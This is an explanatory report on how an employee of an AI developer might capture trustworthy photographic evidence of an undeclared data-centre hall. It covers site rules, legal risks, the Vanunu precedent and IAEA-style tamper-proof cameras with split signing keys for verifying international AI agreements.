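Many AI developers rent space in data centres that other companies run. These sites' published rules differ widely. EdgeConneX lets visitors photograph their own equipment but nobody else's. Centrilogic's *Data Center Visitor Terms & Conditions* require written authorisation to photograph areas that the customer does not lease. Visitors at Centrilogic's sites are under constant surveillance, and by trying to enter they consent to a reasonable search of themselves and their belongings.

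Other sites restrict recording devices as well as photography. HostDime's *US Data Center Policies and Guidelines* prohibit cameras and "personal recording devices" without prior written approval, which, taken literally, includes every smartphone. 3RT Networks' *Colocation Rules and Regulations* (2020) forbid customers from bringing in any photographic or recording equipment. Universities can be strict too. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cyert Hall Data Center Regulations* ban photography and video and require staff to escort all visitors.

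Permission to photograph "your own equipment" would not help the employee much. The equipment belongs to the AI developer, so the developer decides who may photograph it, and a developer with an undeclared hall is very unlikely to agree. The rules above are for shared buildings, and a large developer with a building to itself can set stricter ones.

An employee who breaks the rules may well be seen. According to EdgeCore's *Rules and Regulations*, security cameras monitor the grounds, entrances and other strategic places around the clock, and EdgeCore may have staff accompany anyone on the property.

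Security staff have good reasons for these rules. RAND warns that a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee by posing as somebody who shares their beliefs, and one of its examples is an employee who thinks their organisation should be more transparent. A guard who sees somebody photographing server racks cannot tell whether they are a whistleblower or a spy. The employee may not know that they are helping a spy, so before handing over a photograph they should check that the official really works for the regulator.

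### Sites that follow the rules for classified work

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms or buildings called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive ICD 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, sets uniform security requirements for all SCIFs that the intelligence agencies use. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body, every SCIF in the country must meet these requirements by the end of 2028 under a January 2025 memorandum.

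The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). They sort portable devices by risk. Within the US, the official responsible for accrediting the site may admit them on these terms:

| Risk | Examples | Terms of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Calculators, receive-only pagers | No changes to the device |
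| Medium | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets, devices with microphones | Only after measures that reduce the risk to low |
| High | Cameras, sound recorders, smartphones | Only if the government or a contractor owns the device and needs it for official business, and only after measures that reduce the risk to low |

An employee therefore cannot ordinarily bring in a personal phone with a camera. The site can consider admitting a medium-risk device because its recording and transmitting features can be physically disabled, but an employee could not take photos with a phone whose camera was disabled.

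Anyone who gets permission to bring in a medium- or high-risk device must sign an agreement that lets the government seize it for forensic examination. The site may also register serial numbers, use equipment that detects phones, and search people and their possessions. STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), which reproduces a security checklist for US defence sites, treats portable devices in a classified area as a medium-severity finding if nobody has reviewed and approved them.

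The specifications allow photography for official purposes if the site's written procedures provide for it. The site could therefore have a company camera, but the company would control it and its pictures. The camera would help an outside official only if the company and the official had agreed on how to use it.

### How much of this applies to AI developers?

ICD 705 binds intelligence agencies and their contractors, so an AI developer that does no classified work can ignore it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) proposes that developers adopt much of it anyway. The draft describes how to protect a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft notes that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

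Under the draft, the most sensitive equipment would be in "Red Zones", enclosed spaces that normally have no windows. The rules for these zones would affect an employee with a phone in several ways:

- The zone admits no wireless devices.
- Everyone enters through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops people from following a colleague in.
- Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort.
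- At least two authorised people must be present at all times.
- The company logs everything that escorted people do.

Because two people must be present, it is hard to take a photograph unobserved. The photographer is also easy to identify, because the access records may contain only two names for the time recorded in the credential. But a colleague in the room could confirm the employee's account, and the official might value that more than a signature.

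The strict rules could also apply outside the data centre. The draft lets a secure network include remote offices, for example in San Francisco, but every place with access to the network must be a Red Zone. An employee who could photograph a monitor in such an office today might have to leave their phone outside in 2029.

Most AI sites probably do not work this way yet. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also proposes sites with restricted physical access and limited connectivity, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026, but it leaves the site perimeter, buildings and personnel to a related initiative, according to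 the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### Working without a signal

An employee who is allowed to bring a phone may still be unable to connect it to a network. Server halls often have poor reception, and a shielded room has none. Thiergart and colleagues want Red Zones shielded to keep signals from the equipment from leaking out, but this shielding also stops a phone inside from connecting.

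Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 10 decibels weakens a signal by a factor of 10. Suppose the signal outside is 10,000 times stronger than the weakest one the phone can use. A wall with 60 decibels of shielding would weaken it by a factor of a million, leaving it 100 times weaker than the phone needs. For the racks that run the most sensitive models, the draft requires 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

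The iPhone 18 Pro can still take and sign a photograph in such a room, but without new time tokens, the range of possible capture times keeps growing. If the employee works at a remote site for a week with the phone's radio off, the range is a week long.

The employee also has to wait until after leaving for Apple's servers to check the digital negative and develop it. If the check fails or the picture is blurred, the employee may not get a second chance. During the wait, the phone may hold the only copy, in which case the evidence is lost if the company takes the phone.

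The Pixel 10 has an advantage here because it finishes its credential on the spot. But if the site makes people switch off their phones at the entrance, or the battery runs out, the phone loses the protected clock that Lynch and Hanna describe and can no longer certify the time.

A camera body can sign without a network connection, but the employee must have installed its licence or certificate beforehand. A data centre that allows phones may still require written permission for a camera.

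Satellite navigation does not work in a shielded room either, so a phone may record no position, or its last known position, such as the car park.

In an ordinary commercial data centre, the connection may not be a problem. EdgeConneX offers visitors Wi-Fi, which an iPhone could presumably use to collect its tokens as usual. The network operator might see that the phone contacted Apple, but that would reveal little by itself, because the phone requests tokens regularly whether or not anyone takes a photograph.

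### When the evidence is on a screen

A photograph can show that a hall exists and roughly how many racks it holds, but not what the racks are doing. To learn whether the company is training a model it promised not to train, the official would need job records, internal messages or a dashboard showing how many chips are in use. An employee with a phone can capture these only by photographing a monitor.

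The signature then shows only that a real phone photographed a real monitor, not that the information on the monitor was true. An employee could deceive the official without an image generator, because most web browsers let users edit the text of a page on their own screen. The employee could change "1,200 chips" to "12,000 chips" in a few seconds and photograph the result.

The official can still test what the screen claims. Suppose the dashboard shows 12,000 chips running at full load, and each draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. The site should then use about

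12,000 × 1.5 = 18,000 kilowatts,

or 18 megawatts. If the electricity company's records show 4 megawatts for that day, the dashboard was altered, covers several sites, or means something other than the employee thought. If they show 19 megawatts, the photograph becomes more credible, though the records do not reveal what the chips were computing.

It also helps if the recording shows details that can be checked against the company's own systems, such as a job number, a start time and the name of the person who launched the job. An official can then ask for that particular record. The company could delete or alter it, but would have to do so consistently across backups and logs. Photographs of several different pages also help, because a forger would have to make them all agree.

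An exported copy of the records would be easier to analyse than a photograph. But copying files from a restricted system is likely to be a more serious breach than photographing a screen, and the files might contain secrets unrelated to the employee's concern.

### What the employee risks in law

A company can dismiss an employee for breaking a site's rules on phones, even if the employee's photograph is genuine and shows something illegal. A valid credential strengthens the company's case, because it is good evidence that somebody used a camera at a certain time. If other evidence connects the phone to the employee, the employee will find it hard to deny taking the picture.

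The employee has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the proposal by Thiergart and colleagues, these agreements would get stricter with each clearance level. The lowest two levels involve a standard agreement and consent to monitoring. The third adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, the fourth requires employees to report travel, and the fifth imposes restrictions that continue after they leave.

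The layout of a server hall or the number of chips in it may be a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gives the photograph to a US regulator may be safe from a trade-secret claim, but this protection does not cover giving it to a newspaper or to an official in Brussels. The protection also does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into a computer system to get the material.

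Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation, but their coverage is uneven. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act to certain authorities, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who maintains server racks would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency.

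In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

Classified material is much more dangerous to disclose. In the US, giving it to a newspaper can lead to years in prison, and a lawful report has to go through approved channels, such as an inspector general. But a site built like a SCIF does not necessarily hold classified material. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the rules protect the developer's own secrets. Before taking a picture, the employee needs to know which kind of secret it would show, and should ask a lawyer.

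### Vanunu's photographs of Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu faced many of these problems forty years ago as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona, where he worked from November 1976 until October 1985. He worked partly in Machon 2, an underground plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. Israel had never admitted to having nuclear weapons.

Vanunu secretly took about sixty colour photographs at Israel's Dimona reactor on two consecutive nights in September 1985, according to *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021). *Revealed*, the Sunday Times story that made the photographs public (Hounam, 1986), put the number at "more than 60", while the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair* gives 57. Hounam wrote that Vanunu had smuggled a camera in despite tight security. The site's security staff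 were already concerned about his political contacts.

Vanunu lost the job in a round of cuts that autumn and left Israel in January 1986 with the photographs and notes on how the plant worked. He went to Australia, where the reporter Peter Hounam met him. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls spending two weeks checking the story in Sydney before they went to London to continue.

### How outsiders checked the photographs

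The Sunday Times was cautious because it had recently published diaries of Adolf Hitler that turned out to be fake. Its reporters questioned Vanunu for four weeks. They also asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for scientific flaws in the story. Barnaby found the details accurate, including the flow rates of liquids through the plant, and called the testimony "totally convincing".

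Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, studied the photographs and a transcript. He concluded that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least a decade. British nuclear scientists agreed but asked the paper not to name them. Israel refused to discuss the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

Some senior people at the paper still suspected a hoax, particularly after Vanunu disappeared a few days before publication. The editor, Andrew Neil, printed the story on 5 October 1986. It estimated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times as many as people had thought.

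Later calculations supported much of Vanunu's account. He had said that the uranium fuel rods were two inches (about 5 centimetres) thick, whereas American inspectors had recorded 3.56 centimetres in 1961. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculated that the thicker rods would raise the reactor's load of uranium from about 8.5 tonnes to almost 17. They also used Vanunu's statements about the plutonium in the fuel, the plant's output and how often workers replaced the fuel to calculate the load, and got 17.1 tonnes. Someone inventing the story would have had trouble making these separate details agree.

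The same review found a probable mistake in the published story, which said that Israel produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. That figure follows from Vanunu's report that workers made nine "buttons" of plutonium a week, each weighing 130 grams, during the 242 days a year that the plant ran:

9 × 130 × (242 ÷ 7) ≈ 40,400 grams.

Vanunu had also described a liquid that contained about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre and flowed at 20.9 litres an hour, which gives only about half as much:

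0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin consider the higher figure "most likely incorrect". They suggest that some of the buttons contained older plutonium that Israel was reusing in new weapons, and that Vanunu didn't know this. He could have counted the buttons correctly and still given outsiders a false idea of how much new plutonium the plant produced. An employee who counts racks in a server hall could make the same kind of mistake, for example if half of them are waiting to be moved to another site.

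### What happened to Vanunu

An Israeli intelligence agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where other agents kidnapped him and took him to Israel by ship. Peace Magazine's *Nuclear Treason* describes how he later pressed his palm to the window of a police van to show photographers what he had written on it, including the number of his flight to Rome and the date, 30 September 1986. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he served the full sentence. He spent the first 12 years in solitary confinement according to Arms Control Wonk (2004), or about 11 according to other accounts.

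An employee of an AI developer is unlikely to face anything comparable for photographing a company's trade secrets. The danger would be greater if a government regarded the site as part of its national defence.

### What a signature would have added

Suppose Vanunu had carried an iPhone 18 Pro. The newspaper would have had better answers to some of its questions:

| What the newspaper needed to know | How it found out in 1986 | What a signature would have added |
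|---|---|---|
| Had anyone altered the photographs? | Experts examined them | Strong evidence that nobody had |
| When did Vanunu take them? | His own account | A window of hours, or days if the phone had no signal |
| Did they show Dimona? | Israel confirmed his job, and he knew the plant in detail | Very little |
| Did the equipment make nuclear weapons? | Weapons experts studied the pictures and questioned him | Nothing |
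| How much plutonium did the plant make? | Calculations from the figures he gave | Nothing |

One of the photographs shows mock-ups of bomb components. A signature would have proved that the camera had photographed these objects, but a viewer without expert knowledge might still have taken them for parts of a working weapon, which is why the expert examination mattered so much.

The signature would have been most useful after Vanunu disappeared, because anyone could have checked it without him. The newspaper had lost its only witness, and some of its executives thought the story was a hoax. But a signature would not have convinced a sceptic who thought that Vanunu had photographed a stage set. The paper could print the story mainly because experts had questioned him while he was still available. An official who receives a photograph of a server hall should likewise question the employee early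 and in detail, and keep a record of the answers.

Signed photographs would matter more today than in 1986. A forger then would have had to build sets or paint convincing composites to produce sixty consistent pictures of an underground factory, whereas an image generator can now make them with little effort. An impostor can also prepare for an expert's questions more easily, by using a language model to learn how a plant or a data centre works. Barnaby could be fairly sure that somebody with Vanunu's detailed knowledge had worked on the processes he described. An expert today would have to ask about things that no textbook or model contains, such as which door sticks or who was on shift, and then check the answers with a second employee or against a site record.

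## Could inspectors and operators agree on a trusted camera inside?

An official camera at a strict site helps outsiders only if they and the company have agreed on how it works and who gets the pictures. Nuclear inspectors have used cameras under such agreements for decades, in plants whose owners also have secrets to protect.

### The camera in the nuclear plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors cannot be at every site all the time, so they leave cameras there. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, counted more than 1,400 of these cameras worldwide.

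The agency's Next Generation Surveillance System protects pictures close to the image sensor, much as the iPhone 18 Pro does. A secure core inside the camera contains the sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys, and actively monitors itself for tampering. Three layers of cryptography keep the pictures authentic and confidential. The outer housing also records details of any tampering, so that the agency and its member states can trust the data, according to IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*.

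Months can pass between visits from the agency. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) gives three months as an example of how long such a device must work without failing. The camera therefore has long-lasting batteries in case it loses outside power, and the system stores pictures on site. Some cameras also send the pictures to the agency in real time.

The camera takes still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. At one picture every five minutes, it takes 25,920 in 90 days. Software picks out those that show movement, and inspectors compare them with what the plant reported doing. Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues say in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that this is still a lot of work. They describe a replacement for review software that inspectors had used for more than twenty years.

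The agency also puts seals on containers and on its own equipment. The most common type is a metal cap with unique markings inside. Inspectors take the cap back to headquarters and compare its markings with a record of the originals. An electronic type sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre, logs every time somebody opens the loop, and can trigger a nearby camera.

A broken seal or a failed signature does not prove theft, since a forklift may have hit the camera. But the inspectors no longer know what happened during the gap, so they can't rely on their last count of the material. A second camera with an overlapping view may fill the gap. If nothing does, they may have to count everything again. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that recounting is a common IAEA response to ambiguous findings, but is slow and costly.

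Once a plant has agreed to a working camera, it has to explain any missing pictures. This gives the inspectors an advantage over the official with the employee's photograph, who can infer little if an ordinary photograph has no credential.

The host can still deny inspectors access. In 2021 the IAEA had to reach a deal with Iran before it could service its cameras there and put in new memory cards (UN News, *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme*, 2021).

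### What each side has to be sure of

The inspectors must be able to trust what the camera reports, even though it spends months in the host's building. The host must know that the camera records and sends only what the two sides agreed to. Arms-control specialists call the inspectors' check *authentication* and the host's check *certification*. The two checks conflict because whoever last had the camera alone could have altered it.

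One procedure for measuring equipment in arms control deals with this as follows:

1. Both sides design the device together and keep it simple enough to inspect.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for use and take others home to dismantle. Both sides put their seals on the spares.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

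To see how much the random choice helps, suppose the host examines ten cameras and secretly alters two. The inspectors install one and dismantle three. The host succeeds only if the inspectors install an altered camera and leave the other altered one intact, which has a probability of

2/10 × 6/9 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. Altering more cameras or fewer would give the host a lower chance. With two altered cameras, the host also has a 53% chance of getting caught. But these figures assume that dismantling a camera always exposes the alteration. If it does so only half the time, the host's best chance rises to about 23%.

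Dismantling is difficult because a changed chip can look normal from outside. Baker and colleagues describe checking a sample of chips by removing their layers one at a time and scanning each with a microscope. This destroys the chips, so nobody can do it to the camera that will be used. *Authentication* "remains an open problem in arms control", according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024).

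| Remedy | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Both sides know what the device should do | The finished device may not match the design |
| Random choice among copies | Makes it risky to alter a few of them | Misses a flaw that all copies share |
| Inspection before and after use | Can reveal an opened housing or changed software | May miss an altered chip |
| Limited field of view | Keeps secrets out of the picture | The host knows where the camera cannot see |
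| Managed access, in which the host escorts inspectors and covers sensitive items | Protects secrets during visits | A cover can also hide a violation |

Joint design also takes time. The IAEA spent more than five years developing its current system with other inspectorates, member states and commercial suppliers, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014).

### Cameras in an AI data centre

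Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit dangerous AI development, with ways to check that countries comply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and five include protections for whistleblowers. One of the more ambitious proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large AI training runs. It would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

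None of these agreements exists yet, but some of the tools for them do. Inspectors could count the chips and set up security cameras as soon as they can enter a data centre, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but cites an earlier judgement that the highest level of assurance, with destructive hardware tests and monitoring for active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

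A camera in a data centre would mainly show whether anybody removes chips or tampers with other monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices that log the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Unlike a picture of a rack, methods like these can provide evidence of what the chips are doing.

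AI chips are also easier to move than nuclear fuel. The IAEA can leave long gaps between pictures of a storage area because moving the material may require a crane. Somebody could carry a few AI chips out in a bag, so inspectors would probably want much shorter gaps. A camera taking one picture a second would take almost 7.8 million in 90 days.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for equipment for the narrower purpose of checking that exported chips stay where they should. They found that cameras up to the IAEA's standard are not commercially available. The best substitute they found is an ordinary security camera with a secure chip and certificates, but they could not confirm that it embeds the time or location. They also recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that the second records anyone who tampers with the first.

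In a second proposed method, the facility's staff carry a camera through the building while an outside auditor gives them instructions by live video. The auditor might ask them to open a certain rack or hold up a code, and a fake made with AI would have to show them doing so immediately. This is close to what the employee needs, except that the auditor has to start the session and the company knows about it.

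A camera that works correctly can also film a staged scene. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to replace servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A signed picture of the replicas would have passed every check, but an employee who worked with the servers could have told the inspectors which ones were fake.

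An agreed camera would not help in the employee's original case, because inspectors put cameras in places that a company has declared, and this company has not declared the hall. Koopmanschap and Barten list cameras among the ways to check that monitored sites comply, and whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden sites. They expect hidden sites to become harder to find if dangerous AI needs fewer chips, partly because smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

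Avellar and Grunewald say the IAEA's early focus on individual facilities helped Iraq's secret weapons programme escape notice in the late 1980s and early 1990s. An agreed camera could help the employee if the undeclared hall is behind a locked door in a declared building, but the employee would need some other way to report a hall in another town.

### What the proposals offer employees

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. It suggests guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and giving them channels that can withstand intense state surveillance.

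Baker and colleagues describe such a channel in more detail. They assume that the employee's computer and movements may be under surveillance, so they don't rely on encrypted messages. Instead, they would require the company to regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the company can't tell who reported something.

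At the office, an employee can use a computer to read what the company has declared about their work. Representatives of both sides supervise the computer without seeing the screen. If the declaration lists 1,200 chips and the employee works with 12,000, they can tell the inspectors that it is wrong. This solves much of the problem of evidence that is displayed on monitors. Nobody has to photograph a dashboard, and the inspectors do not have to see the company's confidential files.

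The inspectors still get only the employee's word, and the company could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider this a severe limitation when the stakes are high, because the company or state could employ only people it trusts or keep witnesses away from the inspectors. A signed picture could still support one honest employee against a group of colleagues who deny the story.

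### A camera for employees

Nobody seems to have published a design for an agreed camera that employees can use on their own initiative. The next table outlines one inferred from nuclear practice and the AI proposals.

| Requirement | Possible design | Existing basis | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | Both sides vet the design and a random sample of cameras, and the site's rules permit the device by name | Baker and colleagues propose mutual vetting for sensors and data loggers | Applying it to a hand-held camera |
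| Kept on site | The camera has no radio and stays in a sealed dock between uses, and inspectors collect the pictures | The IAEA stores pictures on site and seals its equipment | The dock, and a log of when the camera leaves it |
| Usable without the employer's consent each time | The agreement gives every authorised employee the right to use it | Baker and colleagues propose regular private contact with inspectors | The right to take pictures |
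| Signed under keys that no single party controls | Several chips in the camera each hold part of the signing key | Harack and colleagues propose locking AI data with keys from both sides | Splitting the key that signs pictures |
| Pictures go only to the inspectorate | The camera encrypts each picture so that only the inspectorate can read it | The IAEA encrypts its surveillance data | Withholding employees' pictures from the host |

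Using the camera without consent is the hardest of these to achieve in practice. The company can discourage it without forbidding it if its own security cameras show who takes the device from the dock. As with the office visits, the solution could be for everyone to take the device, whether or not they have something to report.

Suppose 40 employees take turns carrying the camera on a daily round. Each takes up to 20 pictures wherever their clearance allows, and the camera always stores 20 encrypted files of equal size, filling any unused places with blanks. The company sees every employee make the round but cannot tell whether any of them photographed anything unusual. Its security cameras might still show somebody stopping at the locked door, so the agreed route should include such doors for everyone.

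The inspectors could also give the employee away. If they demand to see the locked room the morning after the employee's round, the company will know whom to suspect. They would do better to wait until several people have made the round, then inspect that room along with others chosen at random. Waiting gives the company time to empty the room, but the inspectors would still have the signed picture.

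The inspectors could load a fresh time token at each visit to help establish when a picture was taken. With monthly visits, the tokens would date a picture only to within a month, so the camera would also need a protected clock like the Pixel's. The camera's log would narrow the time further by showing when each round began and ended.

### The operator's objections

An operator would object first to exposing trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect little danger from inspectors walking through a data centre, because they would mainly see the layout, the equipment and its connections, which they are there to check. They also advise states to keep military equipment and other sensitive assets away from AI hardware, so that inspections do not expose them.

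A hand-held camera is riskier than a person's eyes because it can record a page of text in an instant. Lowering the camera's resolution hides small text only at a distance. If 2,000 pixels cover a 10-metre-wide view, each pixel covers 5 millimetres, so a 10-centimetre rack number is 20 pixels tall but 3-millimetre text on a monitor is unreadable. If somebody moves the same camera close enough to the monitor that the view is half a metre wide, each letter is 12 pixels tall and easy to read. A fixed-focus lens that blurs everything nearer than two metres would reduce this risk. It would also blur serial numbers that inspectors might want, but they could read those in person during a visit.

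The operator may also fear that a spy would use the camera to steal a model. The limit of 20 pictures a day makes this impractical. At half a megabyte each, they come to 10 megabytes a day, so a model whose weights fill one terabyte would take

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 days,

or about 274 years. But the limit does not protect short secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm, and one readable photograph of a whiteboard might do so. The operator could reasonably insist on keeping the camera out of offices and research areas. Employees there would have to rely on the supervised computer instead.

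False alarms are the third worry. An employee may mistake spare racks for an undeclared cluster, or may want to hurt the company. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving to a focused investigation only if doubts remain. In an extreme case, the inspectors could demand that the company switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation, which would be very expensive. They should not do that based on one photograph, even one with a valid signature.

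Suppose employees send 24 worrying pictures in a year. If the company's explanation settles 18 of them and existing records another four, the inspectors investigate only two on site. Rewards could encourage more false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay them only when the inspectors can confirm the allegation independently.

These replies work best for an operator that has already accepted inspections. A company with no such duty would have little reason to install a device for reporting on itself, unless a government required it or offered something in return, such as permission to buy restricted chips.

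### Who holds the keys?

A regulator in California may accept a photograph that Apple has certified, but a Chinese official who receives it as evidence against a Chinese company has reason to doubt it. Apple and Google are American companies, and a US court or intelligence agency might be able to compel them to help. American officials would have the same doubts about a phone from a Chinese manufacturer. Apple did not offer its signing feature in China at launch.

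An agreement between rival states therefore needs a *root of trust* (the key or device on which all the other checks depend) that neither state controls alone. One approach is to give the keys to an international inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties. Inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by states to check each other. The paper recommends a new inspectorate for any multilateral AI treaty and argues that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Baker and colleagues caution that such a body could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of major states.

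A spy could steal even a neutral inspectorate's keys. Splitting the signing key reduces that danger. In the toy signature from earlier, the private key was 675 and the signature on a picture with the hash 685 was 50. Suppose the camera contains two chips, one from each side, and one holds 400 and the other 275, which add up to 675.

Each chip raises 685 to the power of its own number, divides by 1081 and keeps the remainder. The results are 786 and 806. The camera multiplies them, divides by 1081 and gets a remainder of 50, the same signature as before. Anybody can check it with the ordinary public key, but neither side can sign a fake using only its own number.

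Because both chips are inside the camera, the employee needs no one's approval to sign a recording. But the host could build its chip to fail at a time that suited it, which would leave the camera unable to sign anything. If a neutral country supplied a third chip, different arithmetic could be used so that any two chips could sign. A forger would then need to control two of them. The chips would also have to create their parts of the key together, since anyone who knew the whole key before splitting it could keep a copy.

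Encryption needs different rules. Harack and colleagues would lock a newly trained AI model with keys from both sides until the inspectors finish checking it. If the company held one of the keys needed to open the employee's pictures, it could stop the inspectors from ever seeing them. The inspectorate should therefore be able to open the pictures without the company, perhaps with a key divided among officials from several countries so that no single official can secretly read them.

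Anyone who can change the camera's software might bypass all of these safeguards. Baker and colleagues note that a hardware designer usually has the authority to sign updates, and that an agreement would have to prevent abuse of that authority. For the employee's camera, updates could require signatures from all sides, and inspectors could install them in the host's presence.

The sides would also have to agree on who makes the parts. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating computations on several different trusted systems, so that one compromised system does not decide the result. A camera could likewise use signing chips from different countries. These chips would not protect against an image sensor rigged to produce false pictures, so the sides could install two sensors from different makers and compare their pictures, or choose one simple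 sensor and dismantle enough samples to trust the rest.
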